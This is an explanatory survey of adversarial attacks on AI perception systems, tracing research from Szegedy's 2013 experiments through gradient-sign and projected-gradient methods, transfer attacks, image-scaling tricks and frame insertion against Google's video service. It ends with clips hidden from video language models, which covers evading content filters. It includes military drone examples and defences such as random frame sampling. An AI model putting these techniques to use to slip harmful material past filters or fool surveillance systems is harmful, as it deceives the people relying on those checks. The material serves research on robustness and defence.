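# Inserted images, patches and deepfakes that make AI perception systems misclassify what they see

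## How a machine labels an image, and what inserting another image does

Computer vision is the branch of machine learning that turns images and video into labels, such as "stop sign" for a whole photograph or "truck" for one corner of it. A perception system includes the camera's sensor, the image processing, the trained model, and the output that a person or another machine acts on. Someone who can alter the system's input may be able to make it give a wrong label, even when a person still recognises the original scene. Researchers call an input altered for this purpose an adversarial example. One way to make one is insertion, which means placing all or part of one image or video in another.

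Armed forces use perception systems to search surveillance video and satellite images and, increasingly, to guide drones. Search came first, because cameras collect far more than analysts can watch. The satellite company Maxar estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, models find possible targets in live satellite and drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans to deliver vision models to the armed services for autonomous systems, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's research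 agency DARPA, describes drones that identify an object in live video and then fire on it autonomously.

### From scores to a label

A classifier gives a whole image or video one or more labels, each with a score. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through a small case with three possible labels: cat, chicken and dog. For one picture the model computes raw scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. A function called softmax then turns the scores o into positive shares p that add up to 1:

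p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

The result is 21% cat, 69% chicken and 10% dog, and the system reports the highest, chicken.

An attacker who wants the label "dog" needs only to raise the dog score above the chicken score. Raising it from 0.3 to 2.3, with the other two scores unchanged, gives dog 46% and chicken 42%. Changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can move a score that far. This is a targeted attack because it aims at one chosen wrong label; an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. Because the shares must add up to 1, a classifier built this way also cannot answer "none of these", so it will label a picture of a bicycle as a cat, chicken or dog. Developers have to test separately whether pictures given a 69% share for chicken turn out to be chickens 69% of the time, because the share itself doesn't guarantee this.

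An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box round each and labels it. Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, describe its usual parts: a "backbone" that extracts visual features, a "neck" that combines them across scales so that the detector can find both small and large vehicles, and a "head" that outputs the boxes and class probabilities. A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or report an object that is not there or is something else (a false positive). A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each vehicle a lasting identity. Ye and Kyrkou call this sequence of detection and then linking the standard architecture for drone surveillance.

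### One frame's path from the lens to the analyst

Before a drone's camera records a frame of a truck on a road, whoever controls the truck can change how it looks, and an attacker may also be able to disturb the camera. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that disturbs the camera with sound. A drone's camera often hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses motion sensors to hold the picture steady. Sound at the right pitch makes the sensors register movement that isn't happening, the mount corrects for it, and the view drifts. Tracking software relies on objects moving smoothly between frames, so the drift can make it follow the wrong object. The attack needs no access to the video stream. In simulation, the tracker switched to the attacker's chosen object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. The conditions favoured the attacker, because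 the most reliable version needs a sound emitter fixed to the drone beforehand and the scenes contained only the true target and the attacker's object.

The frame next travels from the sensor to the software. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, covers an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it.

Then the software shrinks the frame. A 1920 by 1080 video frame has about two million pixels, while Inception v3, a much-studied classifier, typically takes images of 299 by 299, or about 89,000 pixels. Many shrinking methods give some pixels far more weight than others. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains how an attacker can exploit this with a picture that looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk. The attack does not depend on which model is used, because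 the picture changes before the model receives it.

Many systems also save computation by analysing only some of the frames. This frame sampling changes how much a single frame counts. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, one inserted frame is a three-hundredth of what a viewer watches. If the system samples ten frames and the inserted one is among them, it makes up a tenth of what the model receives. If the inserted frame isn't sampled, it has no effect.

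The model then receives the sampled, shrunken frame. An attacker with access to the developers' files could have tampered with the model earlier. Bastian's diagram of a battlefield system marks eight points of attack, including poisoned training data and direct manipulation of the model. Inserting an image while the system is in use changes only the input to the trained model.

The effect of one wrong output depends on the tracker. In the drone tracker of *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), only a detection with a high score can start a new track. A weaker detection that still clears a lower threshold can keep an existing track going if its box overlaps the place where the tracker expects the object. A single bad frame is therefore often not enough to make a phantom truck appear or a real one vanish. The phantom needs a high score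 to start a track, while the real truck's score has to stay below the lower threshold until its track lapses.

Drones that follow one person tend to use another design, which *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes. The tracker compares each new frame with a reference picture of the target, scores several candidate boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. The drone then flies to keep that box at a constant size. Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer to compensate. The tracker was still following the right person but got the size of the box wrong, so an attack on a perception system need not change a label.

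A human may review the labels as a last step. CSIS stresses that analysts remain responsible for validating Maven's labels. Their review helps catch false positives, because they can see the box on the screen and question it. A false negative produces no box, so an analyst would have to watch the raw video to catch it, which is the work the software is meant to spare them. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that a reviewer who opens a picture at full size may see a harmless image while the model has received a quite different one.

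### One formula for insertion

Let x be the original image, a the inserted image, and m a mask that holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered image x′ is then

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·a

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the original and 40 in the inserted image. With m = 0 it stays at 200, with m = 1 it becomes 40, and with m = 0.25 it becomes 160. Rearranging the formula gives x′ − x = m·(a − x), so the change at each pixel is the difference between the two images, scaled by the mask. Different masks produce what look like unrelated attacks.

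**A patch or pasted object** has m = 1 inside one region and 0 elsewhere. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used this form of the formula to replace a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, without covering the main object. They computed the contents of the square against Inception v3. The result is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern calculated against a model that changes the model's output when it appears in a scene. On 100 pictures not used in the calculation, their patches, restricted to ordinary pixel values, gave the chosen wrong label the highest score in 74.1% of attempts. A pattern computed for one picture and one position failed when they shifted it by a single pixel, so they had to vary pictures and positions during the calculation to get patches that would work elsewhere.

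The inserted image can be partly transparent. *Adv-watermark* (2020) lays semi-transparent university logos over photographs, with a transparency value α from 0 to 255. In the formula, m is α/255 under the logo and 0 outside it.

**A blend** has the same fraction of the inserted image everywhere, like a double exposure. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) tested blends on commercial classifiers that customers reach over the internet and found all of them vulnerable. The success rate was close to 100% when the original supplied only 10–20% of the mixture (m between 0.8 and 0.9). A person would also mostly see the inserted picture at that strength, so the figure is a poor measure of how far people and machines differ. The success rate fell in tests that kept more of the original, which are better evidence of that difference.

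**An inserted frame** requires a mask that covers time as well as space. A video is a stack of images, so m can be 1 for every pixel in a few chosen frames and 0 for the rest. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) uses a similar mask over time to confine small added changes to selected frames. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) appends new frames to a video instead of replacing old ones. Adding blank frames to the end of x first lets the formula cover that case too.

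The formula describes where the inserted material goes and how strongly it shows. The material itself, a, may be an ordinary photograph, a generated face or a pattern computed to fool a model. When the insertion is physical, such as a printed sheet on a roof, the camera captures it as part of the scene, so the mask m depends on distance, angle and anything blocking the view.

### Misread pixels and forged pixels

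"Misclassification" covers two failures that need different remedies. In a misreading, the model's label does not match what the image shows. For example, Inception v3 labeled a picture of a lifeboat "Scotch terrier" after one of the insertions by Karmon and colleagues. With a forged input, the label correctly describes the image, but the image misrepresents the real scene. If someone pastes a photograph of a tank into an aerial image of an empty field and the detector reports a tank, the detector has worked as intended. A rough test is to show a careful person exactly the pixels that the model received. If the person disagrees with the label, the model misread the image. If the person also sees a tank, the input was forged, and retraining the model on tanks will not help.

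An image can change when software shrinks it, so the test has to use the pixels at the model's input. A person who opens the full-size file will disagree with the model's label, but that label may be correct for the small version. Patches can also make it less clear whether the model has misread the image. Many of those that Karmon and colleagues computed contained fur, eyes or the outline of the target class, like a miniature of it. Suppose a classifier must choose one label for a picture with a lifeboat in the middle and something like a terrier in the corner. If it chooses "terrier", it has given the corner far too much weight, but it has not misread every pixel.

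A deepfake is an image or video that someone has made or altered with a generative model, which produces new pictures after training on existing ones, so that it looks authentic. It usually acts as a forged input. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the record of a National Academies workshop panel, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati distinguishes deepfakes, which fool humans, from adversarial examples, which fool a machine's perception. But people have also used deepfakes against automated checks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The count does not separate these methods. A face matcher that accepts a good deepfake may correctly match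 the two faces even though their owner is not in front of the camera. NIST classifies the case as evasion, the category it also uses for altered pixels.

### What an attacker knows and can touch

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Researchers study this case mainly to test how well a system withstands the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some systems return scores, while others return only the final label, which makes it harder to find an input that fools them, though NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows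 the architecture but not the parameters.

People being filmed by a drone cannot query its model, so they would have to rely on transfer, computing an attack on one model and hoping it works on another, or buy the same product. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy a drone of the target's type and reverse-engineer its model, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has an identical gimbal to practise on. Secrecy therefore protects a model in mass-produced equipment less than one that never leaves a government network.

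The access an attacker needs is separate from the knowledge they need. A digital attack edits the image data, so the attacker must have access to the file or feed. A physical attack changes the scene the camera records or disturbs the camera itself, which can be done without access to the computer.

| | Digital: edits the data | Physical: changes the scene or disturbs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Karmon and colleagues' patch, computed against Inception v3 | Xie and colleagues' umbrella, against a drone they built themselves |
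| **Black-box** | Blended images sent to commercial cloud classifiers | The same team's umbrella against three commercial drones; Li and colleagues' sound |

Success in one cell of the table does not imply success in another. An edited file reaches the model as the attacker left it, whereas a printed pattern must work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera. Bastian complained that most academic work up to 2025 had ignored both physical attacks and the full chain from sensor to output.

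## Small pixel changes that alter a label (2013 to 2018)

Much of the later work builds on a digital, white-box experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The team took ordinary photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their published sample, which was picked at random, "ostrich". The two versions of each picture look the same to a person. The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

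Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard, so the team minimised a sum instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here x is the original picture, r is the change and l is the wrong label. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to l. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts, and the team varied it to find a small change that still altered the label.

Random noise does far less damage than changes computed against the model, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added such strong random noise to small pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

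### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a direction that works with a single calculation. Their reasoning starts from the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The score rises most if the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and together they shift the score by

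3,072 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.5

No single input has moved by more than three brightness steps out of 255, a change nobody would see. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03.

In the earlier example with three labels, chicken's score was 1.9 higher than dog's. If the weighted sum is dog's score minus chicken's, the change closes most of that gap, and raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.0125 closes all of it. In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where ε is the limit on each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A larger picture has more inputs, so with weights of the same size, a smaller change to each input is enough.

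A neural network is more complex than one weighted sum, but developers already have a way to calculate how it responds to small changes. Training uses a loss, L, that is low when the model gives the correct label a high share. In a common version, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that share, so a share of 69% gives a loss of 0.37 and a share of 10% gives 2.3. Training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and does the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient, ∇L, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each input alone increased. Slightly brightening an input with a positive number lowers the correct label's share, as does slightly darkening an input with a negative number.

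For a small change η, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each input's gradient times its change. With every change limited to ε, that sum is largest when each input moves by the full ε in its harmful direction. Only the sign of each gradient number matters, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another large classifier, gave to a photograph. They used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. They also tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the method finds the worst possible change exactly. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

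One step works less well on a large network, because the gradient changes as the picture does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time and clipping any pixel that strayed more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point within the limit. The repeated form is known as projected gradient descent:

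x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here α is the size of one step and Π is the clipping. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures and reached nearly the same loss every time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. By 2025 the method was the standard test for new defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

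The same formula works for a targeted attack. The attacker calculates the loss for the label they want and subtracts the sign of its gradient instead of adding it, which raises that label's probability. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, because untargeted attacks on a classifier with 1,000 labels often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They ran each method on 102 photographs, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. Inception v3 still labelled 30.4% correctly after the one-step method and none after the repeated, targeted one. An attacker can make an adversarial patch by restricting the calculation to the pixels under a mask.

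### Attacking a model from outside

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which an outsider rarely has. But changes computed against one model can also fool another, so an outsider can use a different model to compute them. This effect is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of digits in half and trained one network on each half, so the two shared no training pictures. Changes computed against the first network made the second misread 5.9% of a set of test digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%.

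An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, compute the attack on it and send the result to the real target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to models hosted by three companies while seeing only the final labels. They asked the target to label a small set of pictures and trained a substitute on the answers. They then used the substitute's gradients to find where its output changed fastest, made new pictures there, asked for more labels and trained again. The hosted models mislabelled 84.24% (MetaMind), 96.19% (Amazon) and 88.94% (Google) of the resulting adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed only 800 queries to reach the same rates against Amazon and Google.

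These conditions favoured the attacks, because the pictures were small and simple and the researchers had chosen the data on which the companies' services trained the models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran a harder test with five large classifiers and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted attacks computed on one model cut the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. But the typical change was about 23 brightness steps, well above Kurakin and colleagues' limit of 16 for faint noise. Changes of under 2 steps fooled the model they were made for but transferred poorly to the others.

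At most 4% of the examples made to get a chosen label from one model got that label from another. Liu and colleagues did better by attacking four models at once, reasoning that a change that fools several models is more likely to fool another. A fifth model then gave the intended label in 11% to 46% of cases, with changes of about 30 steps. They also sent pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Of the targeted examples made with four models, 76% got labels unrelated to the picture, but only 18% got a label close to the intended one, by the team's own subjective count.

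### Why models are so sensitive

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. That would explain why adding random noise to an image seldom produces an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea because it does not explain why separately trained models should share the same pockets.

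Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks can be fooled because they are too close to linear. Developers build them from parts that behave almost like weighted sums, because such networks are easier to train. Small changes to many inputs then add up, as in the example with 3,072 inputs. If this is right, plain linear models should be just as easy to fool, and they are. An attack should also keep working as the attacker moves further in the same direction, and the researchers observed this too. They argued that attacks transfer between models because models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

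Later measurements contradicted parts of the linear account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions and bend at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more of these bends in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in a random direction. This refutes the strict assumption that a picture and its altered version share one region, though a function can bend often and still increase steadily. The linear account's explanation of transfer, that models learn similar weights, has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five large models were almost at right angles to one another, which similar weights should not produce. Papernot and colleagues had found related gradients in their substitute models, but on much simpler pictures.

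Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data instead. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. A dog's ears would be a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs might be useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing.

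This account predicts that a model should be able to learn from the invisible features alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took training pictures in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that an existing model gave it a wrong label, and then assigned it that label. To a person, the pictures in the new set look mislabelled. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a second version, they replaced each class with one fixed wrong class, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong answer, and the model still got 43.7% right.

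The account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since those trained on similar data would pick up the same invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. They conceded that other causes might exist, and noted that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in any wider sense, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

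*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that some attacks use features of the data while others exploit bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The team trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points, and counted an attack on the original as using features if it also changed the copies' outputs, and as a bug if it didn't. With a very small limit on the change, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs, while larger changes mostly used features. When the team cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured examples built not to transfer, 85.7% went back to their correct label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. There is no sharp line between the two kinds, and the main tests used small pictures. Still, the result fits what Liu and colleagues saw in large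 models, where the smallest changes failed to transfer. Many small contributions adding up explain how a tiny change can move a score so far, but shared features better explain why the same change works on someone else's model.

### Current models

Researchers found this weakness in image classifiers, but it persists in newer systems. Many of these are vision–language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. An encoder first turns the image into numbers for the language part, and *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) describes how the combined model inherits the encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the encoder and concluded that current models remain vulnerable.

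Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) report the most detailed recent figures in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. They altered one picture so that the encoder's output, position by position, came close to its output for a different picture, then asked Qwen3-VL, a model whose weights are public, separate questions about it. An attack counted as a complete success only if the model named the new subject, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original subject was. When each pixel could change by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255, 38.2% of 469 attempts succeeded completely, and in 80.6% the model at least confirmed the new subject. Video was easier to attack, and changes of at most one step per pixel replaced the content completely in 35.9% of 128 clips. Partial successes can also mislead, because the model often merges the two scenes into one plausible description. After the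 team altered a film scene to resemble a clip of someone peeling a potato, the model described a person peeling something with a knife in the film's outdoor setting.

These are white-box results, scored by another AI model, and the team did not check its scores against human judgments. The attack had similar results on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, but on a third, LLaVA-1.5, it did not converge in the number of iterations allowed. Outsiders cannot run the attack on models with private weights. They have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models. Zhang and colleagues note that transfer attacks typically let each pixel value change by up to 8 or 16 steps, so here too an attack from outside needs a larger change.

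### Access to the data, and compression

Changing every pixel is a digital attack, so it requires access to the file or feed, which someone standing under a drone doesn't have. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that all earlier work on neural networks had assumed this access. When they printed and photographed altered pictures, some kept their wrong labels, which opened the way to physical attacks.

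Even when an attacker has access, later processing of the file can undo the change. Compression, for example, discards fine detail, which makes up most of a small adversarial change. Kurakin and colleagues altered pixels by up to 16 brightness levels and then applied blur, noise or JPEG compression to the pictures. These treatments restored the correct label in as many as 80% to 90% of the pictures made with methods that apply changes repeatedly, though never in all of them. Cruder changes made in a single step survived more often, so the method that works best on an untouched file is also the easiest to undo. Adjusting brightness or contrast had little effect.

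Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their video changes survive re-encoding. They altered only the frames that the software would select, so a system that samples at a different rate could pick unaltered ones. An intruder with this much control over a video feed could also replace the picture outright, so the small change is mainly useful when a person is watching the same feed and would notice a substitution.

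## Images placed where the machine looks and people do not (from 2017)

The attacks in the previous section depend on changes too small for a viewer to notice. An attacker can make much larger changes when the system discards most of its input before the model receives it. A video service may analyse one frame in 25, and software that shrinks a photograph may keep one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which frames or pixels the system keeps can replace only those with a different picture, so the model receives the new picture while a viewer still sees almost all of the original. In the insertion formula, the mask m is 1 at the frames or pixels the system uses and 0 everywhere else.

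A person shown exactly what the model received would usually interpret it the same way, so most of these attacks forge the input rather than make the model misread it. Remedies therefore have to change how the system selects its input.

### One frame in every second

In 2017 Google launched the Cloud Video Intelligence API, which labels a video as a whole and each shot in it (the stretch between two cuts). Soon afterwards Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, reported that inserting one photograph every two seconds could replace all of a video's labels. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, then worked out why by running tests on Google's demonstration website that April.

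They began by submitting the same video several times. The service returned identical labels, scores and cuts each time, so its processing was deterministic. Next they made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building, and the service returned labels such as "Building", "Classical architecture" and "Facade". When they replaced the first frame of every second with a photograph of a car, every label concerned cars, from "Audi" to "Family car". When they instead replaced the second frame of every second, or any later one, the labels went back to buildings. Videos of other lengths, frame rates, qualities and compression formats gave the same pattern. The labelling part of the service evidently used only the first frame of each second, so at 25 frames a second it ignored 96% of the video.

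With the sampling rule known, the attack needs no calculation at all. Hosseini and colleagues took three sample videos from Google's own website and inserted one of four photographs into the first frame of every second. Google's clip about animals normally got labels such as "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo". These were its highest-scoring labels after the insertions:

| Inserted photograph | One per second | One every two seconds |
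|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi (98%) | Audi (98%) |
| Building | Building (97%) | Building (89%) |
| Plate of food | Pasta (99%) | Pasta (99%) |
| Laptop | Laptop (98%) | Laptop (91%) |

The other two videos gave nearly the same scores, although the service labelled the plate of food "Noodle" in one of them. When the team inserted one image per second, the labels for the individual shots also all described the inserted photograph. At one every two seconds, half of the frames the service analysed came from the real video, but the labels for the whole video still described only the photograph. When the team inserted it less often, some videos got labels for both the photograph and the real video.

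Hosseini and colleagues also blended the photograph of the car into the sampled frames at 25%, leaving 75% of the original, and again got only labels related to the inserted image. A person shown one of those frames would mostly see the original scene with a faint car over it, so here, unlike in the other results, the model was misreading the frames it received. Because the sampling was fixed, it received only altered frames. They give no success rate for the blend, so it is unclear how many videos and pictures it works for. An attacker who did not need to choose the wrong labels could get entirely irrelevant ones by randomly turning only 5% of the pixels in each sampled frame black or white.

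The service resisted ordinary adversarial examples, a better-known attack, even though a holiday snapshot inserted in the right place fooled it. The team built videos from adversarial examples and reported in one sentence, without figures, that the attack failed. They had expected difficulties because of video compression and because they had no access to the model's weights.

Whether viewers would notice is less certain. At 25 frames a second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, and Hosseini and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture. They do not report testing this on viewers. A viewer might well notice a flash every second without recognizing the image, which is one reason an attacker might prefer the blend.

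The inserted frames can differ from one another. An attacker could fill the sampled positions with the matching frames of a second video, and the service would return the same labels for both videos, although they share only one frame in 25. The team suggested that people could use this to get illegal material past a filter or to plant a video in the search results for some event. In surveillance, a search could miss the part of the footage that matters.

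The team could also control how Google's service divided videos into shots. They could mostly reproduce its cuts by counting the pixels at each brightness level in every frame and marking a cut wherever the counts changed sharply from one frame to the next. Brightening a single frame by 10 steps out of 255 is hard to see, but it shifts every pixel to a different level, and the service reported a cut there. To hide real cuts, the team averaged the frames around each one with their neighbours until the sharp change disappeared. The service then treated each of the three sample videos as one continuous shot.

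### Choosing the frames at random

The remedy that Hosseini and colleagues propose is to analyse just as many frames but to pick them at random. Take a 60-second video at 25 frames a second, with the first frame of each second replaced. It has 1,500 frames, of which 60 are the attacker's. The fixed rule selects exactly those, 60 out of 60. If the system instead picks one frame at random from each second, every pick has a 1 in 25 chance of hitting the inserted image, and the expected number is

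60 × 1/25 = 2.4

The chance of picking at least one is

1 − (24/25)^60 ≈ 0.91

Random sampling therefore seldom excludes the inserted image entirely. It works because the other 57 or 58 frames come from the real video and outweigh the few inserted ones.

Analysing more frames does not change the average proportion that are inserted. If the attacker replaces K of the r frames in each second and the system samples L of the r frames, the sample contains K·L/r inserted frames per second on average. Over a minute, five samples a second would include an average of 12 inserted frames among 300, which is still 4%, though the share varies less from one run to the next.

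The team could not make Google's service sample frames at random, so they inserted the frames at random positions and left the service's fixed sampling rule in place, which is statistically equivalent. Even with two inserted frames per second, about 8% of what the service analysed, the labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video, and none described the inserted picture.

At 8% the inserted picture had no visible effect on the labels, and at 50% it determined them completely. With random sampling, an attacker would have to replace a large part of the video to get from 8% towards 50%, and viewers would notice. Random sampling is an easy and effective defence, at least against this attack.

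Random sampling suits a system that summarizes a whole video better than one that raises an alarm over any single frame. In the worked example, such an alarm would still go off falsely about nine times in ten. Random sampling also doesn't help detect very short real events. An event visible for a fifth of a second fills five frames out of 25, so if it falls within a single second, one random pick per second catches it only 20% of the time.

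Detecting cuts needs denser sampling. Hosseini and colleagues suggest sampling about ten random frames a second and using a higher threshold for declaring a cut, because frames that are further apart differ more even within one shot. The system would no longer locate each cut exactly and might miss very short shots.

### Noise on the closing frames

*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* describes an attack that adds a closing card reading "thanks for watching" to a video and makes computed changes only to the card's pixels. People pay little attention to closing cards, but the classifier treats the card as part of the video. In one example, the classifier still labeled the video "BenchPress" with the plain card added, but labeled it "Surfing" with the altered card.

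The team tested six video classifiers with two altered frames in clips of 28. When they knew the model's weights and computed a separate pattern for each video, they changed the label in 95.1% to 100% of clips from UCF-101, a standard collection of short videos of human actions. The alterations to the frames were smaller than those needed to attack the original frames. The team thinks this is because a card shared by all the videos makes them look more alike to the model, which leaves each one closer to the border with another label.

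The attack is less reliable when the attacker has less information or a more demanding goal. A single pattern used on all videos in the same collection succeeded in 47.1% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the model. Patterns computed on five models changed the sixth model's label in 2.0% to 77.6% of cases. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded in 27.4% to 98.1% of cases.

The clips were also very short, so two frames out of 28 made up 7% of what the model received. A brief card at the end of a one-minute video might supply only one sampled frame in 60, or none. Re-encoding the video could also erase the pattern.

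A system can look for frames whose internal features differ sharply from those of their neighbours. The team anticipated this check and computed patterns that also made the card's internal features resemble those of the original frames. This reduced the difference to about the normal level, but the attack then fooled the model less often. Random sampling also helps here because a short card can supply only a few of the sampled frames.

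### Video language models that sample a few frames

Vision-language models that accept video often take far fewer frames than Google's service did. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, report that most take a small number of evenly spaced frames, such as 8, 16 or 32, however long the video is. In a two-minute video, 16 evenly spaced frames are eight seconds apart. A four-second clip can fit between two of them, so that a viewer would see it plainly but the model would receive none of it. Longer videos have longer gaps between frames and can hide longer clips.

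The team inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asked five models with public weights whether each video contained such material. The attacker knew nothing about the model and sent it no trial queries. When the clip lasted four seconds and was inserted at a random position, the models wrongly answered "no" in 93% to 100% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of material.

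Gaps between frames cannot account for all of these failures. If the frames are eight seconds apart, a four-second clip at a random position contains one of them about half the time, so a model that recognised the material whenever it received such a frame would miss only about half of the clips. Some of the models must therefore have received frames showing the material and failed to report it. One of the five, ShareGPT4Video, selects key frames instead of spacing them evenly, and its omission rate was still 98%.

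Two further tests support this reading. In the first, the team played the harmful clip in the bottom right corner throughout the video, at a fifth of the frame's height and width. Every sampled frame then contained the clip, but the models failed to report it in 71% to 99% of cases. This is partly because the models compress each frame. A typical model reduces a 14 by 14 grid of visual features to 7 by 7, so the corner clip, which covers 4% of the picture, takes up only about two of the 49 remaining cells. In the second test, the team laid the clip over the entire frame at 50% opacity throughout the video, so that neither sampling nor compression could remove it. The omission rate was still 76% to 100%.

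Cao and colleagues attribute this last failure to the language part of the model, which they think gives too little weight to the visual information. When they tested one model's image encoder by itself, it recognised the harmful videos more often than the complete model did with the same input. Even when a model correctly answered "yes", it could get the details wrong. One model placed a crime at 59 minutes in a video of under two minutes.

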